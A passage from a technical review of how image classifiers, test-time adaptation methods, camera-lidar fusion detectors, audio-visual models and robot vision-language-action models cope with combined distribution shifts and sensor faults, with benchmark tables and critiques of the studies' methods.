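L is the classifier's loss, which is high when the classifier gives the right answer a low probability. The derivative shows whether raising δ would increase or reduce the loss. α is the step size, and "clip" keeps δ within its permitted range.

Six perturbations can be applied in 720 different orders, too many to try on every image. The attack therefore gives each perturbation a weight for each position in the sequence. It blends the perturbed images according to these weights, adjusts the weights to raise the loss, and then converts them into a single sequence. This increased the attack's success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet compared with a random sequence. A tester who tries only one arbitrary sequence may therefore underestimate how much harm a combination can do.

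The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on images that an attack has altered. Hsiung and colleagues found that a ResNet50 trained only against the tiny pixel adjustments resisted those but was still vulnerable to colour changes and rotation, alone or combined. They then trained networks on images altered by their composite attack. The accuracy of these networks was on average 30–60% higher than that of earlier adversarially trained networks under the colour and rotation attacks, and 15–22% higher under attacks with all six perturbations.

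So training on one kind of perturbation didn't make networks robust to combinations of others. The comparison can't show whether training on all six separately would have been enough, because the successful networks trained on combinations. The accuracies are also worst cases, measured with the most harmful hue and rotation for each picture, so the error rate on ordinary camera images should be lower.

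### Pairs that change over time

In all of these experiments, the network's weights stay fixed during the test. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts some of the weights as new images arrive, without being given the right answers. A popular method called Tent adjusts them to increase the model's confidence in its predictions. The model can then become confident in wrong predictions and train on them.

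*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tests combined shifts with a new benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Every image has two ImageNet-C corruptions. Over the course of the benchmark, one gradually fades out while the other grows, as when fog turns to rain, and then a third starts to replace the second. The severity of each corruption changes in steps of 0.25 between 0 and 5.

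The benchmark keeps the difficulty of the images roughly constant as the mixture of corruptions changes. Press and colleagues measured the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on 5,000 images for every ordered pair of the 15 corruptions and every combination of severities. The 210 pairs, with 21 × 21 settings each, required about 463 million corrupted images. They then chose paths through the settings along which accuracy stayed near 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) or 2% (Hard). Each difficulty has three speeds and three orderings, which gives 27 runs of 7.5 million images each.

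The table gives ResNet-50's mean accuracy with several adaptation methods. The first column of results is for an older test that applies the 15 corruptions one after another at the highest severity.

| Method | One corruption at a time | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
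| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA and CoTTA seemed safe on the older test, but both scored lower than no adaptation on CCC-Medium. EATA did not have this problem with ResNet-50, but with a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, it scored 38.5% on CCC-Medium against 42.0% for no adaptation. Press and colleagues propose a very simple method, RDumb, which adapts in much the same way as ETA but returns the model to its original weights after every 1,000 batches of images.

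These collapses are not clear evidence that pairs of corruptions are especially harmful, because the two tests differ in other ways too. CCC is ten times as long, its changes are gradual, and its difficulty is steady. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) lists three features of CCC that contribute to collapse, none of which requires two corruptions in the same image: its length, the similar difficulty of its corruptions, and their repetition.

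We can't tell from CCC's accuracies whether two corruptions make each other worse either, because the benchmark lowers the severities of a mixture until the mixture reaches the target difficulty. The calibration measurements could be used to check this, since they include accuracies for about 92,600 settings of paired corruptions, but they cover only one old network.

*RDumb++* (2026), a method for adapting to gradual change, used nine CCC-Medium streams and again a ResNet-50. The streams had one million images each instead of 7.5 million, which makes them weaker tests for slow collapse.

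### When training and test data differ in several ways

Jeon and colleagues illustrate concurrent distribution shifts with coloured shapes from their simplest dataset, a version of dSprites. It has 81 kinds of image, which combine three shapes, three object colours, three backgrounds and three sizes, and the model has to name the shape. Object colour alone can produce any of the three basic shifts. In training, colour can go together with shape in all but one per cent of the images (a spurious correlation), red objects can be rare (low data drift), or blue objects can be missing (an unseen data shift).

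Each of the three types of shift can affect any of three attributes, which gives nine single-shift cases. Two types can be applied to two different attributes in 18 ways, and all three types to three different attributes in six. That makes 33 cases for each dataset, or 165 over five datasets: dSprites, two other sets of simple objects, portraits of celebrities (CelebA) and photographs of clothing (DeepFashion). Three more cases come from datasets with naturally occurring shifts: wildlife camera photographs (iWildCam), satellite images (fMoW) and images of tissue samples (Camelyon17). Jeon and colleagues compared 26 algorithms on the resulting 168 pairs of training and test data, in an analysis of more than 100,000 models.

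Image classifiers did worse on average under combined shifts than under single ones, and worse under three shifts than under two. But the type of shift mattered more than the number. Spurious correlation did the most harm, followed by unseen data shift and then low data drift. Low data drift and unseen data shift did more harm together than separately, but less than a spurious correlation alone. Adding either of them to a spurious correlation made almost no further difference. This comparison relies mainly on dSprites and CelebA, where the training sets for the different shifts could be about the same size. In another dataset, the training sets ranged from 101 to 1,600 images.

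Spurious correlation may dominate partly because of a floor effect, so its dominance may be weaker support for the harder-shift rule than it appears. Suppose a model identifies shapes only by their colour. In the test, each colour is equally common for every shape, so this model gets one third of the images right, the same as guessing among three shapes. Adding an unfamiliar background can't lower its accuracy much further.

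### How well the remedies worked

Jeon and colleagues also tested which training methods help. The next table gives average accuracies, which for the controlled datasets cover both single and combined shifts. "Pre-trained" networks started from weights learned on ImageNet. Augmentation randomly alters the training images, for example by cropping them or changing their colours. De-biasing methods are designed to detect and counteract spurious correlations.

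| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pre-trained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| ResNet50 | 60.1% | 82.6% | 52.6% | 67.8% |
| Augmentation (four methods) | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| De-biasing (three methods) | 64.7% | 77.8% | 47.9% | 61.5% |

On the controlled datasets, augmentation did better than the more elaborate methods, and pre-training helped even more. Methods that helped with one type of shift also tended to help with the others, including types they were not designed for. A developer can therefore learn something about a method's value under combined shifts by testing it on single ones. Jeon and colleagues trained new models for each shift, so their results don't show that a trained model's robustness to one shift carries over to another.

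The evidence for augmentation is weaker on the real-world data. Without pre-training, the augmented networks did slightly worse than the plain ones. With pre-training, they beat ResNet18 by almost seven points, but the comparison may be unfair. For iWildCam, Jeon and colleagues report the same memory use for ResNet50 and all four augmentation methods, more than three times that of ResNet18. This suggests the augmented networks there were ResNet50s, although they describe ResNet18 as the backbone for every algorithm. If ResNet50 is the right baseline for all three datasets, the average gain from augmentation is only half a point.

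Jeon and colleagues also tested general-purpose models, which received the images and a list of possible labels without any training on the datasets. These are the results for three of them, using the best of the prompts tried:

| Model | Controlled datasets (average) | iWildCam | fMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-large | 86.2% | 13.7% | 23.5% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 88.2% | 4.6% | 16.3% | 51.1% |
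| GPT-4o | 82.6% | 51.8% | 25.6% | 58.1% |

In Camelyon17, the model has to decide whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, so a score of 50% is no better than chance. Scores also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. LLaVA-1.5 scored from 49% to 86% on dSprites with different prompts, and choosing the prompt with the best test score overstates how well the model performs.

These numbers are a poor measure of robustness to combined shifts. The models didn't train on the artificial training sets, so they never learned from them to associate red with squares, and their accuracy was the same whichever shift those sets contained. Their failures on the real-world datasets probably come from unfamiliar subject matter. Fine-tuning raised LLaVA-1.5's scores to 91.1% on iWildCam, 72.7% on fMoW and 95.3% on Camelyon17. All three models also date from 2024 or earlier, so their low scores don't establish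 the limits of current models.

The controlled tests are artificially balanced so that every combination of attributes is equally common. Colour then gives no clue to the shape, and a model can't score well by relying on it, which makes the tests useful for diagnosis. But a balanced test can't predict accuracy in use. Suppose a model gets 95% right when the colour matches the training pattern and 40% when it doesn't. It would score 58% on the balanced test, where only a third of the objects match, but 92% in a place where 95% of them match. A report should give the accuracy for each combination so that readers can weight the results to fit their own situation.

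### Several shortcuts at once

Jeon and colleagues never put two spurious correlations in the same training set, but real pictures often have more than one. For example, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) points out that in ImageNet's volleyball class, both the background and another object can reveal the label. Researchers call such cues shortcuts because a model can use them instead of learning what a volleyball looks like.

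Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to study image classifiers that can rely on more than one shortcut. The task is to classify a car by its body type, and in training both the background and a nearby object usually match the correct class, so a model can use either as a shortcut. The 8,000 training images are split equally between two classes, so only the shortcuts are unbalanced. On both UrbanCars and ImageNet, they found that methods for reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. They report that their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, reduces reliance on several shortcuts without this effect.

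*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on a simple linear model that adds up the contributions of different cues. As an invented example, suppose a classifier adds 1.5 points for the car itself, and adds or subtracts 1 point for the background and 2 for the nearby object, depending on whether each one suggests the right answer. The classifier is right when the total is positive. Now suppose training removes the background's influence and leaves the other weights unchanged.

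| Misleading cues | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Background | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Object | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The change improves the score of the group with both cues misleading, which had the lowest score. But the model now misclassifies the group with only a misleading object, because a helpful background had been making up for the object. Alavi similarly proves for the linear model that covering more of the shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group but can lower it on others. Alavi found the same pattern in experiments with deep networks on synthetic and real images.

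The training method in Alavi's analysis edits images, for example by replacing the background, while keeping their labels. It depends on an automatic check that each edit leaves the right answer unchanged. In the linear model with noiseless data, accepting a single edit that changes the right answer can make the classifier ignore the car.

Testing a repair therefore requires a score for each group before and after, not just an overall score. With two shortcuts there are four groups, as in the table, and a test that flips only the shortcut just repaired would miss the group that got worse.

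### Why the studies recommend different remedies

Mason and colleagues favour modular networks, while Jeon and colleagues found that simple augmentation worked best. The two results are compatible because the models failed for different reasons.

A network with separate modules for correcting blur and inverted colours can correct both in an image of a letter, even if it was never trained on the two together. Such modules don't help when a model misclassifies a red heart because it has learned that red things are squares, since the image has no corruption to correct. Randomly changing colours in training makes that rule unreliable, so the model has to use shape instead. Jeon and colleagues hesitated to create extra shifts from image corruptions because augmentation "might directly address these shifts".

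Modules work only if something identifies the corruptions in each image at test time. That may be possible when a camera can report its own fault, but it is hardly possible for an arbitrary photograph from the web. Augmentation needs no such information, so it is the more practical starting point for most developers, even if modules turn out to handle known corruptions better.

Neither study compared the two remedies on the same task, and the difference between their baselines may matter. Mason and colleagues trained their plain network on one of the six corruptions at a time. In Jeon and colleagues' test, RandAug had the best average of the augmentation methods for networks trained from scratch. It applied three random operations to every image in the controlled datasets, so its networks were trained on combinations. The networks that Hsiung and colleagues trained on combined attacks had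 the same advantage. A useful experiment would be to train Mason and colleagues' plain network on random pairs and triples of corruptions, then test it on longer sequences. If it did as well as the modular network, developers could get the same robustness without identifying each corruption first.

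## How do systems with several sensors cope when weather and sensor faults coincide?

The classifiers in the last section received one picture at a time, so they had no other source for the information a corruption removed. A self-driving car usually carries several sensors, and one may record what another misses. Cameras show colour and texture, which help to distinguish a pedestrian from a post, while lidar measures distance and works in the dark.

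A fusion model combines the two. BEVFusion, an object detector from 2023, does this in three steps:

1. One network converts the camera images into features, which are numbers describing each part of the scene. Another does the same for the lidar points.
2. The model places both sets of features on a grid that represents the road from above.
3. A further network reads the camera and lidar features in each cell and uses them to locate cars, pedestrians and other objects.

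### Why a second sensor may not help

Fusion protects against sensor failure only if the sensors tend to fail at different times. Suppose each of two sensors is useless on one trip in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in 10,000. If heavy snow causes all of the failures, both fail on one trip in 100, and the second sensor gives no protection.

Snow can affect both lidar and cameras. *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that snowflakes absorb and scatter the lidar's laser pulses, add false points to its data, and hide objects from the camera. Weather can also cause further faults. *Multi-weather city* (Mușat, Fursa and colleagues, 2021) mentions condensation on a cold lens and raindrops on a windscreen that act as a second lens. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, adds dirt and hardware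 damage, and notes that the operators of one self-driving shuttle stopped the service whenever its wipers had to run continuously.

Even in good weather, a fault in one sensor can remove the protection of having two. If camera frames go missing, the model has only the lidar, and the camera can't make up for gaps in the lidar data. Misalignment is harder to notice because both sensors still work. If a bump shifts the camera slightly, the model puts the camera's and the lidar's features for the same pedestrian in different cells.

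### Camera and lidar faults together

Hao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, tested fusion models on nuScenes, a collection of drives by a car with six cameras and a lidar. Their benchmark has 16 types of corruption, each at three severity levels:

- Five affect both sensors: fog, snow, motion blur, spatial misalignment and temporal misalignment.
- Two affect only the cameras. Camera Crash removes the images from two, four or five cameras, and Frame Lost drops individual frames at random.
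- Three affect only the lidar. Cross Sensor removes 8, 16 or 20 of its beams, Crosstalk adds false points, and Incomplete Echo removes many of the readings from some echoes.
- Six combine one of the camera faults with one of the lidar faults.

MSC-Bench tests simultaneous faults but never combines a fault with fog or snow, so it doesn't cover cases such as a car losing a camera in a snowstorm.

Hao and colleagues tested six models that detect objects in 3D and four that draw detailed road maps, all published between 2022 and 2024. They score a model's resilience as its average accuracy over the three severity levels, as a percentage of its clean accuracy. The table shows the scores for Cross Sensor, the most damaging lidar fault, with and without a camera fault. The numbers in brackets are the relative-product predictions. Each is the product of the two single-fault scores, because these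 are already relative to clean accuracy.

| Model | Camera Crash | Frame Lost | Cross Sensor | Camera Crash and Cross Sensor | Frame Lost and Cross Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Object detection* | | | | | |
| CMT | 71.7 | 70.4 | 65.2 | 47.7 (46.7) | 45.8 (45.9) |
| DeepInteraction | 62.0 | 60.7 | 45.4 | 33.8 (28.1) | 33.8 (27.5) |
| TransFusion | 71.5 | 71.0 | 39.8 | 37.9 (28.5) | 37.7 (28.3) |
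| SparseFusion | 66.3 | 65.1 | 41.3 | 42.3 (27.3) | 41.1 (26.9) |
| BEVFusion | 64.5 | 64.5 | 30.3 | 30.3 (19.5) | 30.3 (19.5) |
| Is-Fusion | 69.2 | 67.8 | 47.4 | 38.1 (32.8) | 37.7 (32.1) |
| *Map construction* | | | | | |
| MapTR | 62.6 | 58.1 | 63.3 | 33.3 (39.6) | 30.6 (36.8) |
| HIMap | 38.1 | 35.3 | 65.3 | 19.3 (24.9) | 19.4 (23.0) |
| MBFusion | 52.6 | 46.3 | 50.3 | 25.5 (26.4) | 22.7 (23.2) |
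| GeMap | 46.4 | 39.0 | 89.0 | 32.4 (41.3) | 29.1 (34.7) |

No model kept half of its clean accuracy under either pair of faults, but the faults interact differently in the two tasks. Most of the object detectors did better than multiplying the effects of the separate faults would predict. TransFusion, for example, kept 39.8% of its accuracy with the lidar fault alone and 37.9% when cameras failed as well. This is probably because these detectors rely mainly on lidar, so losing cameras makes little further difference once the lidar data are poor.

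All four map models did worse than predicted. GeMap lost only 11% of its clean accuracy when the lidar lost beams, presumably because the cameras supplied most of the information it needed. When the cameras had already failed, losing the same beams reduced its remaining accuracy by 30%, which looks like the loss of a backup cue. GeMap's score with both faults was 32.4%, below even the additive prediction of 35.5%.

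The product rule's predictions in brackets are probably slightly too low, because each pair seems to use the same severity level for both faults. The scores should then be multiplied at each level before averaging, which gives a higher figure when both scores fall with severity. The map models therefore probably fall short of the predictions by a little more than it appears, and the detectors probably exceed them by a little less. The type of lidar fault also matters. All four map models again did worse than predicted on pairs with Crosstalk, but better on pairs with Incomplete Echo.

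BEVFusion's results are suspicious. Camera faults alone reduce its accuracy by more than a third, yet adding a camera fault to any lidar fault changes its score by no more than 0.01 points. It seems more likely that the camera faults never reached the model in the paired tests than that the model stops using its cameras entirely when the lidar has even the mildest fault.

Hao and colleagues call the effects of Camera Crash, Frame Lost and Incomplete Echo on object detection "minimal" when each occurs alone, but in their own table the detectors lost between 26% and 55% of their accuracy. They also write that snow reduced the map models' mean average precision (mAP), a standard accuracy score, to between 19 and 24. Those figures are resilience scores, and the actual mAP was about 12 to 18.

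Snow was still remarkably harmful to the map models. For MapTR and GeMap, it did more damage than any of the six pairs of faults, and for HIMap and MBFusion it did more than most of them. The object detectors kept 72% to 83% of their accuracy in snow. A single cause that affects both sensors can thus be worse than two separate faults. (The severity levels are not comparable, and the heaviest simulated snowfall was 70 mm per hour.)

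Two related benchmarks also corrupt data from both sensors at once. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) found that lost frames reduced the accuracy of fusion models more than crashed cameras did, and the same was true of the map models in MSC-Bench. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) uses 13 corruption types, including four combinations such as Camera Crash with Crosstalk.

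### Stacking weather effects on a camera image

None of these tests adds a dirty lens to bad weather. Mușat and colleagues did this in 2021, for cameras only, in an early attempt to stack weather effects. They started with Cityscapes, a set of annotated street photographs taken under overcast skies, and altered them in two stages:

1. Three image generators turned each photograph into a night scene, a wet one and a snowy one. They learned these styles from other collections, without needing photographs of the same street in both conditions.
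2. Another generator added water droplets on the lens, both to the original photographs and to the three altered versions. It learned from pairs of clear and droplet-covered images.

This produced seven new versions of the dataset, three of which combine two effects: wet with droplets, snow with droplets, and night with droplets. The weather effect is applied before the lens effect, which matches the physical order. The cars and pedestrians stay where they were, so the original annotations still apply.

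The generated images were meant as training data. Mușat and colleagues fine-tuned Mask R-CNN, a standard detector at the time, on them and tested it on real photographs from four other collections. They report improvements in every condition, often by more than 10 percentage points of average precision.

The evidence for the stacked conditions is weaker than this suggests. On BDD100K, one of the four collections, training on generated night or wet scenes helped a lot, but training on wet scenes with droplets made almost no difference. Training on droplets alone made the detector much worse. The generated droplets may not be realistic enough: adding them to wet scenes raised the FID from real photographs from 87 to 182, and adding them to night scenes raised it from 87 to 152. (Part of the increase may simply mean that few of the real photographs contained droplets.)

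The four collections together supplied only 14 real night photographs with droplets. The real photographs in each condition also come from different streets, so comparing scores across conditions wouldn't show whether droplets and darkness make each other's effects worse.

### Simulated and recorded degradation

Wang and colleagues recorded real conditions to find out whether simulated weather, such as the generated droplets, affects a model in the same way as real weather. They drove about 700 km in and around Beijing in the winter of 2023–24 with a camera, a lidar and two radars that also measure height. The dataset has 10,117 labelled frames, including simulated ones. The conditions include light and moderate snow, fog, strong light, tunnels, misalignment and blurred images.

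They trained detectors on clean recordings, then tested them on the real degraded recordings and on clean ones with simulated degradation. The table gives the average precision for cars. SMOKE is a camera-only detector, and PointPillars here uses only lidar. Each range covers the results from the simulation programs that alter data from the sensor the detector uses.

| Condition | SMOKE, recorded | SMOKE, simulated | PointPillars, recorded | PointPillars, simulated |
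|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8–31.4 | 54.1 | 15.1–33.2 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4–22.4 | 58.2 | 18.6–33.2 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 | 37.6 | 24.4 |
| Strong light | 22.4 | 15.5–31.5 | 31.1 | 24.6–33.2 |
| Blurred image | 15.0 | 23.3–29.6 | | |

For the camera, the simulators were most accurate in light snow, where one program came within about 9% of the recorded score. In moderate snow and fog, all of them made the camera's task too easy. But simulated snow seems to harm lidar far more than real snow does.

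The lidar comparison is misleading, however, because the recorded and simulated tests use different scenes. PointPillars scored exactly 33.2 in light snow, moderate snow and strong light simulated with one program, and in strong light and tunnels simulated with another. This is probably its score on unaltered data, which would mean that those simulations didn't affect it. If so, PointPillars did much better in real snow than in clear weather. Snow can't plausibly have helped that much, so the snowy recordings probably contained easier scenes.

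The camera result is more convincing. SMOKE scored 38.8 on images the simulation had left unchanged and 9.1 in real moderate snow, even though the snow scenes seem to have been easy for the lidar. Scenes that are easy for lidar may still be hard for a camera, however. A fairer test would record the same streets in clear weather and in snow, and add simulated snow to the clear recordings.

Some of the published scores also seem to be wrong. PointPillars and Focals Conv, a detector that combines sensors, have identical results on two different measures for lidar in recorded fog. The large differences in these tables are safer to rely on than the exact values.

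S2R-Bench contains real combinations of weather and sensor faults, but it doesn't test them as combinations. About 41% of the real frames come from night drives. The blurred images come from snowy days, when a large difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures left mist or dust on the camera. A recording can therefore contain snow, darkness and a misted lens together, but Wang and colleagues report it under one heading. The simulated version adds blur to a clean image without adding snow, which may explain part of the gap between 15.0 and the simulated scores. Calculating the interaction between snow and mist would require recordings, in similar scenes, of snow through a clear lens and of mist on a dry day.

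*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) adds simulated camera faults to real driving videos. The dataset has ten short clips from Michigan, seven filmed by day and three by night. It includes a clean version of each clip and 600 corrupted versions in total, covering 12 corruptions, such as rain, motion blur, glare and an obstructed lens, at five levels each. It applies each corruption separately, so no clip has both rain and an obstructed lens. The dataset also has no lidar data.

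DRIVE-C's three night clips combine real darkness with a simulated fault, in 180 versions. But the day and night clips show different scenes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of darkness. DRIVE-C also gives each clip a "sensor health" score calculated only from the type and level of the added corruption. Rain at level 3 therefore gets the same score at noon as at midnight, although the camera probably captures much less at midnight.

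### When sound and picture fail together

A single cause can also degrade both inputs to a model that recognises events from video and sound. Wind, for example, can shake a camera and drown out its microphone. Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues (2025) built the *AVROBUSTBENCH* benchmark around such cases by altering the test sets of four existing collections: AudioSet, VGGSound, Kinetics-Sounds and Epic-Kitchens. The first three contain clips about ten seconds long, and the last contains longer kitchen videos filmed from the camera wearer's viewpoint.

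Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels, making 75 in all, and affects both video and audio. "Rain" adds drops to the video and a recording of hard rain to the audio. "Smoke" adds grey haze and fire sirens. "Interference" rotates some frames and silences parts of the audio, as if someone were fiddling with the equipment.

The benchmark therefore combines damage to two modalities, usually with a plausible common cause. The link is weaker for digital corruptions such as Gaussian noise, where the two kinds of damage share little more than a name and a severity level. The benchmark doesn't combine different causes, such as rain and smoke, or different severity levels, such as heavy rain on the microphone and a few drops on the lens.

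Maharana and colleagues tested eight models. UAVM, CAV-MAE and EquiAV learned from labelled examples of the test categories, as did TBN and TIM, which they used only for the kitchen videos. AudioCLIP, ImageBind and Wav2CLIP learned general links between sound and pictures without training for the task. These are the accuracies on VGGSound at the highest severity, averaged over the 15 corruptions:

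| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Absolute robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAVM | 65.8% | 27.4% | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| CAV-MAE | 65.5% | 35.5% | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| EquiAV | 61.9% | 33.8% | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| AudioCLIP | 26.8% | 11.1% | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| ImageBind | 28.2% | 10.3% | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Wav2CLIP | 24.3% | 5.0% | 0.81 | 0.21 |

Absolute robustness is one minus the drop in accuracy, while relative robustness is the share of clean accuracy that remains. Which models count as robust depends on the measure. Wav2CLIP has a better absolute score than CAV-MAE, but only because its clean accuracy was lower, and it kept about a fifth of that accuracy, so the relative measure is more useful here. Neither measure shows whether damage to the sound makes damage to the picture more harmful, because that also requires knowing the accuracy with each one damaged alone.

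Maharana and colleagues also tried test-time adaptation on VGGSound and Kinetics-Sounds, starting from CAV-MAE. They found that general methods such as Tent often overfitted and that improvements were minimal overall.

READ, a method designed for sound and video, adjusts the attention weights that determine how the network combines them. It does well when only one of the two is damaged, probably because the network can then rely on the other. When both were damaged, it performed worse and became biased towards one of them. Tests that damage only one modality can therefore miss this kind of failure.

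The paper's own method, AV2C, adjusts the same kind of weights but learns mainly from clips on which the model is already fairly confident. It also favours clips whose predictions differ from recent ones. The paper reports improvements on VGGSound but doesn't claim the same for Kinetics-Sounds.

### Ignoring only the damaged part

A car can't wait for a model to adapt over thousands of examples. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, propose a fusion method that estimates which parts of each sensor's data are reliable before combining them. If mud covers one corner of the lens, the model should ignore that corner and still use the rest of the image. The method, VG-SAF, works as follows:

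1. During training, a program damages a camera image or lidar scan and records how badly it has damaged each point, from M = 0 (untouched) to M = 1 (destroyed).
2. The network learns to estimate an uncertainty V for each point. The target for damaged data is V = V₀ × exp(αM), where V₀ is its estimate for the clean version. With α = 3, the uncertainty of a destroyed point should be about 20 times as high as that of a clean one.
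3. Before fusion, the model multiplies the features in each cell by exp(−ηV), where η is a learned positive number. Features from very uncertain cells shrink almost to zero.
4. The model also gives each sensor an overall weight between 0.15 and 0.85. The two weights add up to 1.

Tao and colleagues tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 36 routes with an average length of 1.5 km. For each route they drew one of eight camera faults and one of five lidar faults at random, and applied the camera fault, the lidar fault or both to every frame. So the test truly combines faults, but it draws them independently rather than from a shared cause such as a storm. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction such as running a red light:

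| Model | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight fusion | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

VG-SAF outperformed TransFuser, a well-known fusion model for driving, by 13.7 points when both sensors were damaged, 10.5 points when only the camera was damaged, and 8.5 points when only the lidar was damaged. These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of about 5 to 7 points, so the ranking of the three gains is uncertain.

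The relative-product rule can't be applied because the results don't include a score for undamaged sensors. For TransFuser, the rule would predict the measured 24.5 if that score were 47.7. If the score is higher, the two faults together did less harm than predicted, and if it is lower, they did more.

The gain may also come partly from the training rather than the fusion method. The test faults come from the same catalogue that VG-SAF trained on, although the routes and random seeds were new and some faults were more severe. Tao and colleagues say all the models had the same training data, but it isn't clear whether the other models also trained on damaged inputs.

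A separate experiment was designed to isolate the effect of the fusion method. With about half of the data from both sensors damaged, the typical error in the planned path was about 0.3 metres with the weighting and 1.3 metres without it. The weighting seems to have been switched off in a network trained to use it, which would exaggerate its benefit. Training a second network without the weighting on the same damaged data would give a fairer comparison.

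One result also suggests a limit to the approach. When both sensors were damaged, the model sharply reduced the lidar's influence but increased the camera's as the damage grew worse. The two sensor weights must add up to 1, so reducing one always raises the other, even if neither sensor should get more weight. The model also produces a separate estimate of how uncertain its planned path is, which Tao and colleagues suggest passing to a safety controller. When both sensors are badly damaged, slowing down or stopping is probably a better response than any choice of weights.

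## What happens when a robot's scene, camera and starting position change together?

The car models in the last section mostly had to recognise their surroundings. A robot arm also has to act on what it sees, so an early mistake can affect everything it does afterwards.

Most recent tests of combined shifts in robotics use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, one network converts the image into features, and a language model uses them and the instruction to produce codes for small movements of the arm and gripper. The robot moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, one attempt can last 220 to 520 steps.

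*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors accumulate over these steps. If the model misjudges where an object is, the arm sets off in the wrong direction, and the next images come from a position it should never have reached. A test on single images can't detect this accumulation.

Small shifts can cause many failures because their effects accumulate over a task, but accumulation alone doesn't make two shifts worse together than their separate effects suggest. Suppose a moved camera gives each of 300 movements a 0.1% chance of ruining the task, and an unusual starting position gives each a 0.2% chance. The robot succeeds in 74% of attempts with the first change and 55% with the second. If the risks add at each movement, it succeeds in 41% with both, as the relative-product rule predicts. The interaction is harmful only if one change increases the damage that the other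 does.

### Fifteen pairs of changes

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) used *LIBERO-Plus* to look for such interactions. The benchmark alters LIBERO's tasks in seven ways: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures and image noise.

The pairwise test did not vary the wording of instructions because the models largely ignored it. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. In another test, a model told to pick up the butter still picked up the alphabet soup, which was the target in the original task.

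The other six changes form 15 pairs. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each change alone and under each pair. Their "compositionality gap" starts from four success rates: s₀ with no change, s₁ and s₂ with one change each, and s₁₂ with both. If S is the sum of the four, the gap is

Δ = s₁₂/S − [(s₁ + s₁₂)/S] × [(s₂ + s₁₂)/S].

The first term is the share of all successes that occur with both changes present. The two terms in square brackets are the shares that occur with each change present, whether or not the other is. This looks different from the rules described earlier, but it simplifies to

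Δ = (s₀ × s₁₂ − s₁ × s₂) / S².

The gap Δ is therefore zero exactly when s₁₂ = s₁ × s₂ / s₀, which is the relative-product rule. But its size is hard to interpret. For a new background and a moved camera, Δ is only −0.016, even though the success rate is almost 13 percentage points below the prediction.

The table gives success rates as percentages, with relative-product predictions in brackets. The predictions use OpenVLA-OFT's score of 97.1% on unaltered tasks.

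| | Alone | With background | With lighting | With camera | With starting pose | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 71.8 | 57.0 (63.4) | 57.2 (60.7) | 36.0 (42.3) | 24.4 (28.9) | 44.6 (52.8) |
| Background | 85.8 | | 67.1 (72.5) | 37.7 (50.6) | 30.0 (34.5) | 51.1 (63.1) |
| Lighting | 82.1 | | | 39.7 (48.4) | 29.7 (33.1) | 54.0 (60.5) |
| Camera | 57.3 | | | | 19.1 (23.1) | 36.7 (42.2) |
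| Starting pose | 39.1 | | | | | 22.2 (28.8) |
| Noise | 71.5 | | | | | |

All 15 pairs fall short of the prediction, by 3 to 13 points and by 6.6 on average. A chi-square test finds 12 of the shortfalls significant at the 5% level. The test is too cautious, because it allows for more random variation than a success rate near 97% can have. With the correct spread for each rate, all 15 are significant, provided the 2,000 trials are independent. (They may not be, if they repeat the same few tasks.)

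The result still depends on the choice of rule. Eight of the 15 pairs did better than the additive rule predicts, so a tester who used that rule would report both harmful and helpful interactions. Background with noise and background with camera are the clearest evidence that the combination itself does harm, because they fell furthest below even the additive prediction, by 9 and 8 points respectively.

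### Does entanglement explain the shortfall?

Fei and colleagues conclude that the changes act as "coupled noise sources in feature space" and reveal entanglement in what the model has learned. In an entangled network, the features that encode an object's position might also depend on the background, so a new background would change how the network responds to a moved camera.

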